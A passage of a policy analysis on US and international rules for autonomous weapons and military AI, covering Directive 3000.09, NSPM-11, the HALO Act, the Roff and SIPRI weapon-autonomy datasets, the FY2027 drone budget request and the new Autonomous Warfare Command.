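Congress should know more than the public. A law passed for the 2025 budget year requires annual reports through 2029. According to its text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the reports must list every lethal autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved under the directive and every one that received a waiver. Those lists would show whether the senior review restrains anything, which can't be determined from the directive's wording. An amendment passed for 2026, also in AGORA, requires the department to notify Congress of any new waiver within 30 days and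 to give its rationale and expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

### Software that proposes targets

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Decision support software usually falls into the last group. The directive would govern a guided missile but not the software that put a building on the target list, even in a headquarters with more proposed targets than its reviewers can check. The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, still apply to that software. They require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and systems to have methods and data that people can audit, but they do not trigger a senior review.

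*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing this gap. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, so software that selects targets and commands drones to attack them should count as one even if it runs only on a server. CSIS wants the US to build such software faster and to manage it under proper rules.

But CSIS's proposed definition would not cover the software in the overloaded headquarters either. A person there approves every target, so the software never selects and engages anything "without further intervention by a human operator". Even nominal approval excludes a system from both the current definition and the proposed one.

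Some proposals in Congress address AI that informs decisions on using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House plan that would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" such decisions. The plan names operational planning, target development and the choice of munitions. According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", or to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. That would extend the directive's standard to planning software, but, like the directive, the bill does not spell out what the judgement would consist of. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June 2026.

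The military's targeting doctrine may be moving the other way. In June 2026 Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, relayed a Western press report based on internal Pentagon documents. According to that report, people initiate actions under the current rules, but a revised doctrine describes a possible transition to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. A second-hand account from a Russian state outlet is weak evidence, especially for exact wording. If the account is accurate, the change would be significant because people would supervise attacks that they now start themselves.

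### The "AI-first" strategy and NSPM-11

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on speeding up AI adoption. Its aim, as quoted by NOTUS, was "becoming an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, vendors would have to let the military put their models to "any lawful use", and the order implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints. The AI company Anthropic soon refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. "Lawful" is a weak limit on autonomy in particular, since American law and policy do not prohibit autonomous weapons, so the directive matters more if suppliers cannot set their own limits.

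On 5 June President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of Defense, whom it calls the Secretary of War, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update. It also ordered annual reviews, whereas the department had previously needed to renew the directive only every ten years. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. The department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. If it did issue one, the defence committees should still have been told, because since late 2023 the law has required the department to notify them of any change within 30 days.

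The memorandum does give some idea of what the president wanted. Its vocabulary differs from that of the directive:

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard for people | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities"; commanders stay accountable |
| Main standard for machines | The weapon works as expected and stays within the intended time and area | AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable |
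| Speed | Two senior approvals for most autonomous weapons, with exemptions and a waiver | Agencies speed up adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" |

The memorandum never mentions human judgement. It says competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but sets no standard of oversight for a strike. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An armed force could meet that definition by noticing a bad strike and correcting the software before the next one, whereas human judgement over the use of force normally has to come before the weapon hits. The chain of command is also a different safeguard from human judgement. It identifies who answers for an attack, but it can be intact even if nobody in it has examined the target.

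This does not show that the Pentagon will drop the older standard. The memorandum covers intelligence agencies, cloud contracts and hiring as well as weapons, which is a reason for its broader terms, and it calls for rigorous testing. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very concerned about the update because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the order, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

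### The HALO Act

A department can rewrite its own directive but not a statute, which only Congress can change. On 8 June, three days after the president's order, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, known as the HALO Act, in the U.S. Senate, which referred it to the Committee on Armed Services. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

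Much of the bill would write the directive into law, including the two senior approvals and most of the exemptions, but some requirements would be stricter. A "designated commander" would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", whereas the directive requires only appropriate levels of judgement. Each weapon would need records of its targeting data, its decision logic and what its operators did, detailed enough for investigators to check compliance afterwards. Defensive systems would lose their exemption if they covered densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

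Even so, the bill would not require a person to approve every strike. The designated commander would be responsible for "each engagement or class of engagements", and a class could contain many attacks. The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, which makes responsibility clear. But that officer is often the person least able to examine a particular target.

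Under another clause, a weapon on an unmanned platform that loses its communications link must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator has not previously selected. The 2012 directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which the 2023 version omits. The bill's wording may leave a gap, however, because it covers "general classes or specific types of targets" as well as individual targets and specific groups. On one reading, an operator could select a whole class in advance, such as one model of radar, and the drone could then search for examples of it after the link failed. Under the directive, selecting a type of target is not enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous. The committee would need to settle which meaning it intends.

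The bill's passage on evaluation is the closest it comes to testing whether AI is replacing human judgement. It allows testers to study whether operators have "enough time to exercise judgment" and can reject or challenge the machine's recommendations, which are two of the conditions that separate support from nominal approval. But these studies are optional, while tests of the software's robustness are compulsory. The bill also applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It would cover a weapon that uses AI to recommend targets, but might not cover a separate planning program with no weapon attached.

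### Britain, NATO, China, Russia and Israel

Other governments have made similarly flexible promises. In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's Ministry of Defence insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set on the system beforehand. Under the second option, a commander could launch a weapon restricted to a fixed area and period and then leave it alone. The ministry's 2018 concept note *Human-Machine Teaming* had treated the division of labour as a search for the best mix of people and machines, which could change as the machines improved.

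NATO's AI strategy of 2021, which the allies revised in 2024, has six principles of responsible use that closely resemble the Pentagon's. The allies promise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy does not specify which decisions a person must make during a strike.

China's position sounds stricter but may prohibit little. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. An unacceptable weapon would be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all of these features to be banned, very few will be. An armed force would have little use for a weapon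 it could not stop or predict, and the law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. A drone that hunts for radars but accepts an order to abort would still be allowed. China's promise of human control therefore permits weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous.

Russia accepts the need for human control but argues that each state should choose what form that control takes, and that existing international law is sufficient. Like Russia, Israel opposes a new binding treaty. It has told the UN talks that human judgement will always be part of the process, and that people can apply it at different stages of a weapon's life, including design and testing. If judgement at the design stage is enough, almost any weapon meets the requirement. Britain's policy at least ties human involvement to the context in which forces use the weapon.

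None of the five positions guarantees that people will have the time, information and authority to use AI as support for their own decisions rather than nominally approve its output. The positions differ more on what to ban than on this. They deal mainly with autonomous weapons, and much less with staff who approve targets from a machine-generated list.

### The US-Chinese understanding and the UN talks

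In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of their meeting. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China said more generally in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

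Bessent's words are evidence that the leaders discussed the matter, and perhaps that neither wants to be seen defending machines that decide alone, but not that either army has accepted a limit. "Involved" could mean approving each target, supervising a swarm or signing a campaign plan, and without a written agreement neither side can hold the other to any of these.

The UN talks on a written rule began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that have called for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The US does not support a ban, and argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with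 less risk to civilians. It has instead promoted a non-binding political declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a treaty that most others want. The General Assembly decides by vote, but its resolutions do not bind states that reject them. In December 2024 it backed further consultations by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among the opponents. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding instrument by 2026, and the expert group was due to report to the convention's review conference that November. According to Just Security in July, the core goals remained unmet, partly because governments still disagreed about what a lethal autonomous weapon is.

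## Counts of what existing weapons do without people

In the first three years of the UN talks, diplomats usually mentioned only two or three weapons in service that might already be autonomous, such as Israel's Harpy. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked what else armed forces had. According to *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, compiled a database in response. Her database is the source of the 2016 press reports that the US military uses AI more often to replace operators than to help them.

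### Roff's survey

Roff started with the five largest arms exporters, which together had about three-quarters of the world trade: the United States (31 percent), Russia (27 percent), and China, Germany and France (5 percent each). She then collected public information on deployed weapons from each country's largest arms makers. Her summary in the ICRC meeting report *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) described the sample as the five countries' missile and bomb arsenals, with over 230 entries. Roff and Moyes's project slides, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, gave the number as 256. The published version had 284.

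Roff coded each system on 15 functions. Fourteen were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the system can navigate, identify targets or decide to engage. She scored the other, fire control, from 0 to 4. She chose yes-or-no codes to avoid arguing over whether a weapon is "autonomous" or merely "automatic". A ship's gun that senses an incoming missile, ranks it against other threats and fires without an operator gets a one, meaning yes. So does a weapon that matches an object against its library of targets and attacks it.

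Most of the functions were used to calculate three indices, for self-mobility, self-direction and self-determination. Each index is a weighted sum with a maximum of 1.0. The scores compare weapons with each other, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that a weapon is half autonomous.

The table applies the scheme to two missiles, using illustrative codes rather than Roff's own. One is a simple heat-seeking missile that a soldier aims at a helicopter. The other is Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone, which can search an area for armoured vehicles by itself, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017).

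| Index | Functions it combines | Heat-seeking missile | Brimstone searching an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-mobility | Moving, homing, navigating, persistence (staying in an area) | Moving, homing | Moving, homing, navigating |
| Self-direction | Identifying targets, telling images apart, ranking targets, acquiring them, and an item labelled "Weapon Multi" | Acquiring, if locking on counts | Identifying, telling images apart, acquiring, probably ranking |
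| Self-determination | Deciding to engage, sharing data with other systems, setting goals, changing goals, learning | None | Deciding to engage; sharing data when several fly together |

If every function in an index counted equally, the heat-seeking missile would score 0.5 for self-mobility and zero for self-determination. The Brimstone would score 0.75 and 0.4.

Homing was the most common function in Roff's data and one of the oldest. Engineers made most of the early progress on homing and navigation from the 1960s. In the 1970s and 1980s, better sensors and processors let weapons identify and rank targets. Very few deployed weapons could wait over an area until something matched their target library, though many of those in development could. None could set its own goals. Some could change plans after launch, mostly by changing route. In Conn's summary, most "smart" weapons score high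 on self-mobility and self-direction, while few, if any, are capable of self-determination.

### From homing to "replacing humans"

Roff concluded from this that armed forces were developing autonomy not to fight alongside people "but to displace them", despite the Pentagon's calls for human-machine teaming. Defense One's article on the survey, which also ran in The Fiscal Times as *Is Artificial Intelligence Gaining the Upper Hand in the US Military?*, went a little further and reported that AI was "increasingly" replacing human decision-making. Rosenzweig quoted that article on the legal site Lawfare and wrote that in practice the answer to whether AI was replacing people was increasingly "yes".

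This inference is flawed because homing, such as a missile's heat-seeking, replaces a person only if someone steered the weapon before. Some guided missiles need an operator to send them directions by wire or radar, and homing takes over that job. But nobody steers an unguided bomb after its release, so adding a seeker makes it more accurate without taking over anyone's task. In both cases a person still chooses the target and decides to fire.

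The person who decides to fire can also be wrong. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* suggests that whoever fired on Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014 may have mistaken the airliner for a military transport. The missile system was good at finding aircraft but poor at telling airliners from military transports, so its automation did not correct the mistake.

None of the 14 yes-or-no variables records who did a task before the weapon arrived, or whether a person can still change the result. At most, the fire control scale might reflect part of an operator's role. "Displace" is therefore Roff's interpretation of the codes, not a count.

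Her data could have tested the claim about decision-making, because "engagement decision" was among the variables. But neither Defense One nor Popular Science reported how many of the 284 systems had that function. Roff's own summary for the ICRC also casts doubt on the claim. She wrote that target "selection" in current weapons may be better thought of as "detection", since a weapon can only fire on target types already in its library. If the target is a location or an object marked with a laser, a person has chosen it.

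Roff was right that the weapons she surveyed showed little sign of centaur warfighting, in which people and machines work as a team. A missile that flies for miles to its target does not work with a person in that way. But her survey is weaker evidence for her broader conclusion, because Robert Work expected much of the teaming to take place in cockpits and headquarters, which a sample of missiles and bombs did not cover.

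The label "AI" also misled readers, because much of what Roff counted was decades-old automation. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported a year later that machine learning for target recognition was still confined to experiments. Deployed software compared sensor data with stored templates, recognising tanks by shape and height, for example, or submarines by sound. Roff's survey is therefore weak evidence on whether modern AI replaces human judgement or supports it.

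Roff's concern about the future is more persuasive than the headline. She expected stealth drones to operate over enemy territory without communications, so they would have to attack and replan without human input. Popular Science added that designers would probably make such weapons wait for human approval, but that military leaders might find the wait too long and encourage full autonomy.

Roff also told Conn that keeping a human "in the loop" was an unhelpful idea. She said nobody expects aircraft to go to war on their own, so there will always be a person in some loop. She worried that armed forces would give weapons "more things and vaguer tasks". Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) summarises a paper she published that December, which argues that weapons that learn are unacceptable because commanders would struggle to foresee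 their effects.

### SIPRI's dataset

By April 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen's count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) covered 381 systems from 12 countries, including Israel. Of these, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed, and it was unclear whether the other 11 were armed. Developers had finished work on 225 of the 381.

The dataset leaves out guided missiles, bombs and torpedoes, which made up much of Roff's sample. Boulanin and Verbruggen excluded them mainly because listing them all would have been a study in itself. They also doubted that these weapons belonged in a discussion of autonomous weapons, because the vast majority only travel to, track and hit targets that people have assigned. The two surveys mostly count different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

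Movement was again the most common use of autonomy. Of the 336 systems that could move, 277 could direct some of their own motion. Targeting came second, with 154 systems, which fall into four groups:

| Role of the software in targeting | Systems |
|---|---|
| Advises an operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Advises an operator, but may also be able to attack alone | 31 |
| Can attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
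| Finds targets from an unarmed (in one case unclear) system | 24 |

Of the armed systems, 49 (28 percent) could attack on their own. Including all 31 uncertain cases would raise the share to 46 percent. So even in a dataset without ordinary guided munitions, most armed systems could not complete an attack by themselves. Those that could were mainly defences against incoming projectiles and generally had a human supervisor.

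Some of these defences do work that no person ever did. An active protection system shoots down rockets and missiles just before they hit an armoured vehicle. SIPRI found 17 models, seven of them in use, and all could run the whole sequence without a person. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires from at least 400 metres away, so there is no time to ask the crew. Such a system reduces the need for heavy armour, so it partly replaces armour rather than a crew member.

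Loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then dive on a target, are closer to what critics fear. Most were remotely controlled, but four operational models, all Israeli, could find, track and attack targets on their own after launch. Their fully autonomous mode seemed to be reserved for attacks on air defences. Germany, Britain and the United States had started similar projects but cancelled them because of cost, technical problems and controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not always control. Roff wrote that the trend towards displacing people was even stronger among weapons in development, but such weapons do not always reach service.

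SIPRI's figures leave out guided munitions, which makes them less alarming than they might otherwise be. The ICRC (2016) pointed out that some missiles and torpedoes select a target after launch, within an area that people have chosen. Encapsulated torpedoes, which lie in wait underwater for long periods, can also do this. Boulanin and Verbruggen discuss a few such missiles outside their dataset, of which only the Brimstone was in service. These weapons are a small part of the world's guided munitions, but they are the ones in which software, rather than a person, chooses the individual target.

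Definitions can change the totals even for a single kind of weapon. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can attack on their own under human supervision. SIPRI found at least 89 countries with automatic air defences, but its map of them also includes "semi-automatic" systems.

### Later catalogues

Both datasets are more than nine years old and predate the mass use of drones in Ukraine. Later catalogues are smaller. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2021) describes ten examples, including a loitering munition and an unmanned boat. Because the examples are hand-picked, they illustrate what weapons can do but not how common a feature is. The campaign's monitoring team still tracks existing and newly announced weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring*. This tracking can reveal new capabilities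 but does not provide a complete count.

Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023) covers 24 loitering munitions from around the world. Its sources include manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' press releases, news reports and social media. Watts and Bode say that they had neither used the weapons nor watched tests of them, and that they found some public descriptions of "autonomy" vague or contradictory. They ask readers to treat the entries as indicative. SIPRI's researchers looked for three independent sources on each system but often could not find them, and they graded the reliability of each piece of information with a colour code.

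Manufacturers may also describe the same weapon as more autonomous to impress a buyer or less autonomous to reassure a government worried about killer robots. As with Anduril's drones, a company's advertisement can describe the operator's role differently from its chief executive. These errors may not cancel out, so adding more weapons to a catalogue would not necessarily make its totals more accurate.

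### Capability and use

A description of what a weapon can do does not show how armed forces use it. South Korea's Super aEgis II is a gun turret that can detect a person about 3 kilometres away in daylight. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to do everything alone, including warning the person and firing. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. The company told the BBC that all its customers used that mode, but a yes-or-no measure of whether a weapon can attack alone would still record the turret as "yes".

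Israel's Harop loitering munition can also attack on its own. Azerbaijan reportedly kept a person in the loop when it used the Harop against six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers, in April 2016. Watts and Bode call such unused features "latent" and say they cannot tell which autonomous features armed forces have used.

Each of Roff's 284 entries is a weapon model, so a missile that an army buys by the thousand counts the same as a turret with a handful of users. If the list had included twice as many rare models with homing, homing would have looked more common without any change on the battlefield.

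Roff also noted in her ICRC summary that armed forces can combine several weapons, none of which is autonomous on its own. A commander might send linked aircraft, boats and loitering munitions into an area to destroy air defences, knowing where they will strike but not what they will hit. Roff thought autonomous weapons were more likely to appear this way than as a single new machine. An inventory that codes each weapon separately would list only the semi-autonomous parts.

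SIPRI's dataset covers weapons and robots, so it leaves out almost all software used in headquarters. It includes 24 systems that look for targets and pass on what they find, but most of these are surveillance drones and similar machines. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention an alleged American project that searched the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers, which falls outside the dataset because it ran on neither a weapon nor a robot.

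This gap has become more serious. SIPRI reports that policy discussions have widened since 2023 from autonomous weapons to include AI for targeting, planning and intelligence. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth foresees the United States using "agentic" programs, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Their planned uses range from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (2026). Suppose such a program lists buildings and a pilot destroys each one with a laser-guided bomb. Roff's method would record the bomb's guidance and SIPRI's would leave the bomb out, but neither would record the program that chose the buildings.

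## What budgets, contracts and requirements pay for

Budgets cover headquarters software as well as weapons, so they include some of what the inventories leave out. They also show which promises a government is prepared to fund. If armed forces want AI to support people, their budgets should include training, testing and ways to check a machine's output, as well as the machines. The US request for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, is a useful case because it contains the largest sum the Pentagon has ever sought for drones.

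### The $54.6 billion request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The group tests drones and the software that coordinates them, and it absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era initiative to buy thousands of cheap drones. Jules Hurst, who was performing the duties of Pentagon comptroller, told reporters when presenting the request that "manned-unmanned teaming is the future of combat," according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

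Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. The breakdown below is from Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026).

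| Purpose | Request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Defending against enemy drones and other uncrewed systems | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy (machines that coordinate with each other) | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% |

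Less than a third of the money would buy uncrewed systems, and about half would go to logistics and defences against drones. A drone that carries ammunition to the front may replace a truck driver, but it does not choose targets.

Uncrewed systems may also still need human operators. The Army plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones for combat units over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. If a soldier has to fly each one over a video link, this purchase will create work for operators. Collaborative autonomy could reduce that work by letting one person direct many drones. It is the item in the table most directly related to replacing operators, and it makes up about a twelfth of the total.

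Officials have described what the money is for differently. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, stressed new capabilities and said that research funds do not usually buy a large lot of any one thing. An unnamed official told Task & Purpose that the request covered procurement, operations, maintenance, training and sustainment. By October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was talking about hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems within the year and millions later. The request is therefore a better guide to the scale of the Pentagon's ambition than to what it would buy.

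The official also said the group would have up to five years to spend the money. Spending over the full five years would average about $10.7 billion a year, with more of it early on, so the increase would be less abrupt than it looks.

The group's request is part of a wider plan. In April the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) listed $350 billion that the Pentagon hoped to get through reconciliation, including $102.5 billion under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", second only to the $113.1 billion for the defence industrial base.

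### What Congress offered

The committees that write the spending bills offered the group far less than requested. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion, about 2 percent of the request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an "additional" $3 billion for the group, spread across the armed services. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the total would be $4 billion, or about 7 percent. Both figures are proposals. The Congressional Research Service reported over the summer that Congress had not yet passed either the defence spending bill or the annual defence authorisation bill.

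The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names drones among the areas that need more money. It objects to paying for core priorities with one-time funds, not to autonomy. Almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only about half of the defence money in it. The committee moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into the regular budget, for drones, fighter jets and missile defence.

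The rest of the money is in doubt. Novelly (2026), in *‘A terrible risk’*, reported in June that Senate appropriators had made another defence reconciliation bill less likely. Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion through reconciliation in October, although Oliverio notes that this may not be the same money as the group's $53.6 billion. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which makes such a bill less likely still. The $54.6 billion is a request that has mostly gone unfunded, so it does not measure spending on autonomous weapons.

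The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in June that without budget reconciliation the department would make trade-offs against "exquisite weapons and systems", meaning its most advanced and expensive equipment. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) quotes him asking how many of those the department was willing to give up for "low-cost autonomous weapons". That trade would replace one machine with another, though it would also affect people if the department gave up crewed aircraft rather than missiles.

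### Decision support, training and testing

The Pentagon also wants money for AI outside weapons. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) reports a request of $58.5 billion for AI and for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the effort to link sensors, headquarters and weapons across the armed services. It puts the request for "autonomous and remotely operated systems" at about $54 billion.

That $54 billion covers different things from the $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. It includes $39.2 billion from the reconciliation request, which equals the $53.6 billion minus the money for defences against drones. The other $15 billion or so comes from elsewhere in the budget.

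On these figures, AI and command networks would get slightly more money than uncrewed systems. But the AI and command network category is broad and can include computing and communications for weapons as well as staff, so it does not measure spending on decision support.

Spending on training, interface design and testing would best show whether the Pentagon is paying for people to understand and correct its machines, but the published totals don show how much would go to each. None has its own line in the $53.6 billion breakdown. Some training money may be in the $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel, and a contractor may design and test an operator's screen as part of a larger contract. The Senate bill likewise combines research, development and testing into a single $203 billion sum.

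Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that in May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation roughly in half and allowed seven days for the change. That office, which independently checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began developing clearer test procedures in spring 2026, but then lost staff to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order.

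Over the same period, the Pentagon sped up adoption. Its January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that are not set by statute. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an AI evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but by August the department had set up none of them, and all three deadlines had passed.

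Kane and Chaudhry favour wider use of AI and argue that poor testing will slow its adoption, because operators bypass systems they don't trust. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so he has a position in this debate. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, also reports that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians.

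These cuts have reduced independent checks on test results, though the armed services and contractors still test what they build. Kane and Chaudhry say the department relies on suppliers' own benchmarks for AI, so a commander may have no independent measure of how often a model is wrong. Without that measure, neither the commander nor the staff can know how closely to check the model's recommendations.

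### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also building an organisation to use these machines. In April, Hegseth told Congress that he would soon announce a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare, under an existing combatant command. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and proposed a separate combatant command for robot warfare, led by a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", powers that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services.

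A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. Its chief executive is Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the schedule that West and his deputy issued on 30 November:

- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics
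- by 31 December, consult Congress about the command's purchasing and service-like powers
- by 7 January 2027, nominate a commander
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability, when the command can start doing its job in a limited form

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress passes no legislation, the memo says, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so a weaker version of the command could begin work without a new law.

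The command's approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare, quickly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange". Winning the cost exchange means forcing an enemy to lose or use up weapons that cost more than the ones sent against it. The mission does not mention human judgement, though a one-sentence mission might not be expected to. It suggests that the command's leaders will measure success by cost and quantity, both of which improve when one person can direct more machines.

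The instruction on career fields is better evidence that people will keep a role. The Army already has a robotics specialty for warrant officers, the technical experts who rank between enlisted soldiers and most commissioned officers. Oliverio reports that Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, said at the Association of the United States Army's annual meeting in October that these officers could keep their skills long enough to teach other soldiers. An army that expected robots to fight without people would have little reason to create such a career. But a small group of specialists could supervise a very large number of drones, and they might not have time to intervene.

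At the same meeting, Hegseth asked officials to help him remove obstacles without new legislation. "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away," he said. Some of those rules may be pointless paperwork, but others may protect the time and information that operators need. Directive 3000.09 is one of the rules that the department can change without Congress.

### "Substitute" and "empower"

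Two official statements about autonomous systems appear to contradict each other. On its *Autonomous Warfare* page, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, promises competitions that "substitute machines, fires and electrons for our troops in harm's way". "Fires" are weapons such as artillery and missiles, and "electrons" presumably refers to electronic warfare. Brigadier General Anthony Gibbs, who runs a new Army office for autonomous systems, says of soldiers, "Our aim is not to replace them but to empower them" (John, 2026, *U.S. Army Activates CPE Mission Autonomy*).

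DIU's promise applies only to troops "in harm's way", and Gibbs was talking about the same people. He described machines that would scout, lay smoke and cue suppressive fire for a "fully autonomous breaching operation". Breaching means opening a path through obstacles such as minefields, often under enemy fire. Gibbs hoped this could happen "without the humans in those dangerous situations".

If his plan works, machines will clear the path instead of soldiers. So the two offices want much the same thing but use "replace" differently. DIU applies the word to the task, while Gibbs applies it to the soldier, who would stay in the Army and presumably do something else. The statements would conflict only if the Army then decided it no longer needed that soldier.

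There are good reasons to want this kind of replacement. Benjamin Jensen, a specialist in future warfare at CSIS, told Task & Purpose that a drone could hold a frontline position in place of a service member, and "that saves life." Preserving human involvement is not a good reason to keep people clearing mines by hand.

Neither statement deals with the people who authorise force. In a robotic breach, a commander might choose the place, approve each target for suppressive fire and stop the operation if civilians appeared. Or the machines might identify targets so quickly that the commander approved whatever they found. Either way, no soldiers would be in the minefield. DIU's list of interests includes computer vision and "ATR" (usually short for automatic target recognition), so its competitions may also affect who identifies targets. Gibbs's other aim, to reduce soldiers' "cognitive load",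 could mean anything from a clearer display to software that makes choices for them.

### What buyers ask for

Requirements and contracts should be more informative than slogans because they specify what a supplier must deliver. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the Pentagon's rules for buying software give programme offices enough direction on AI.

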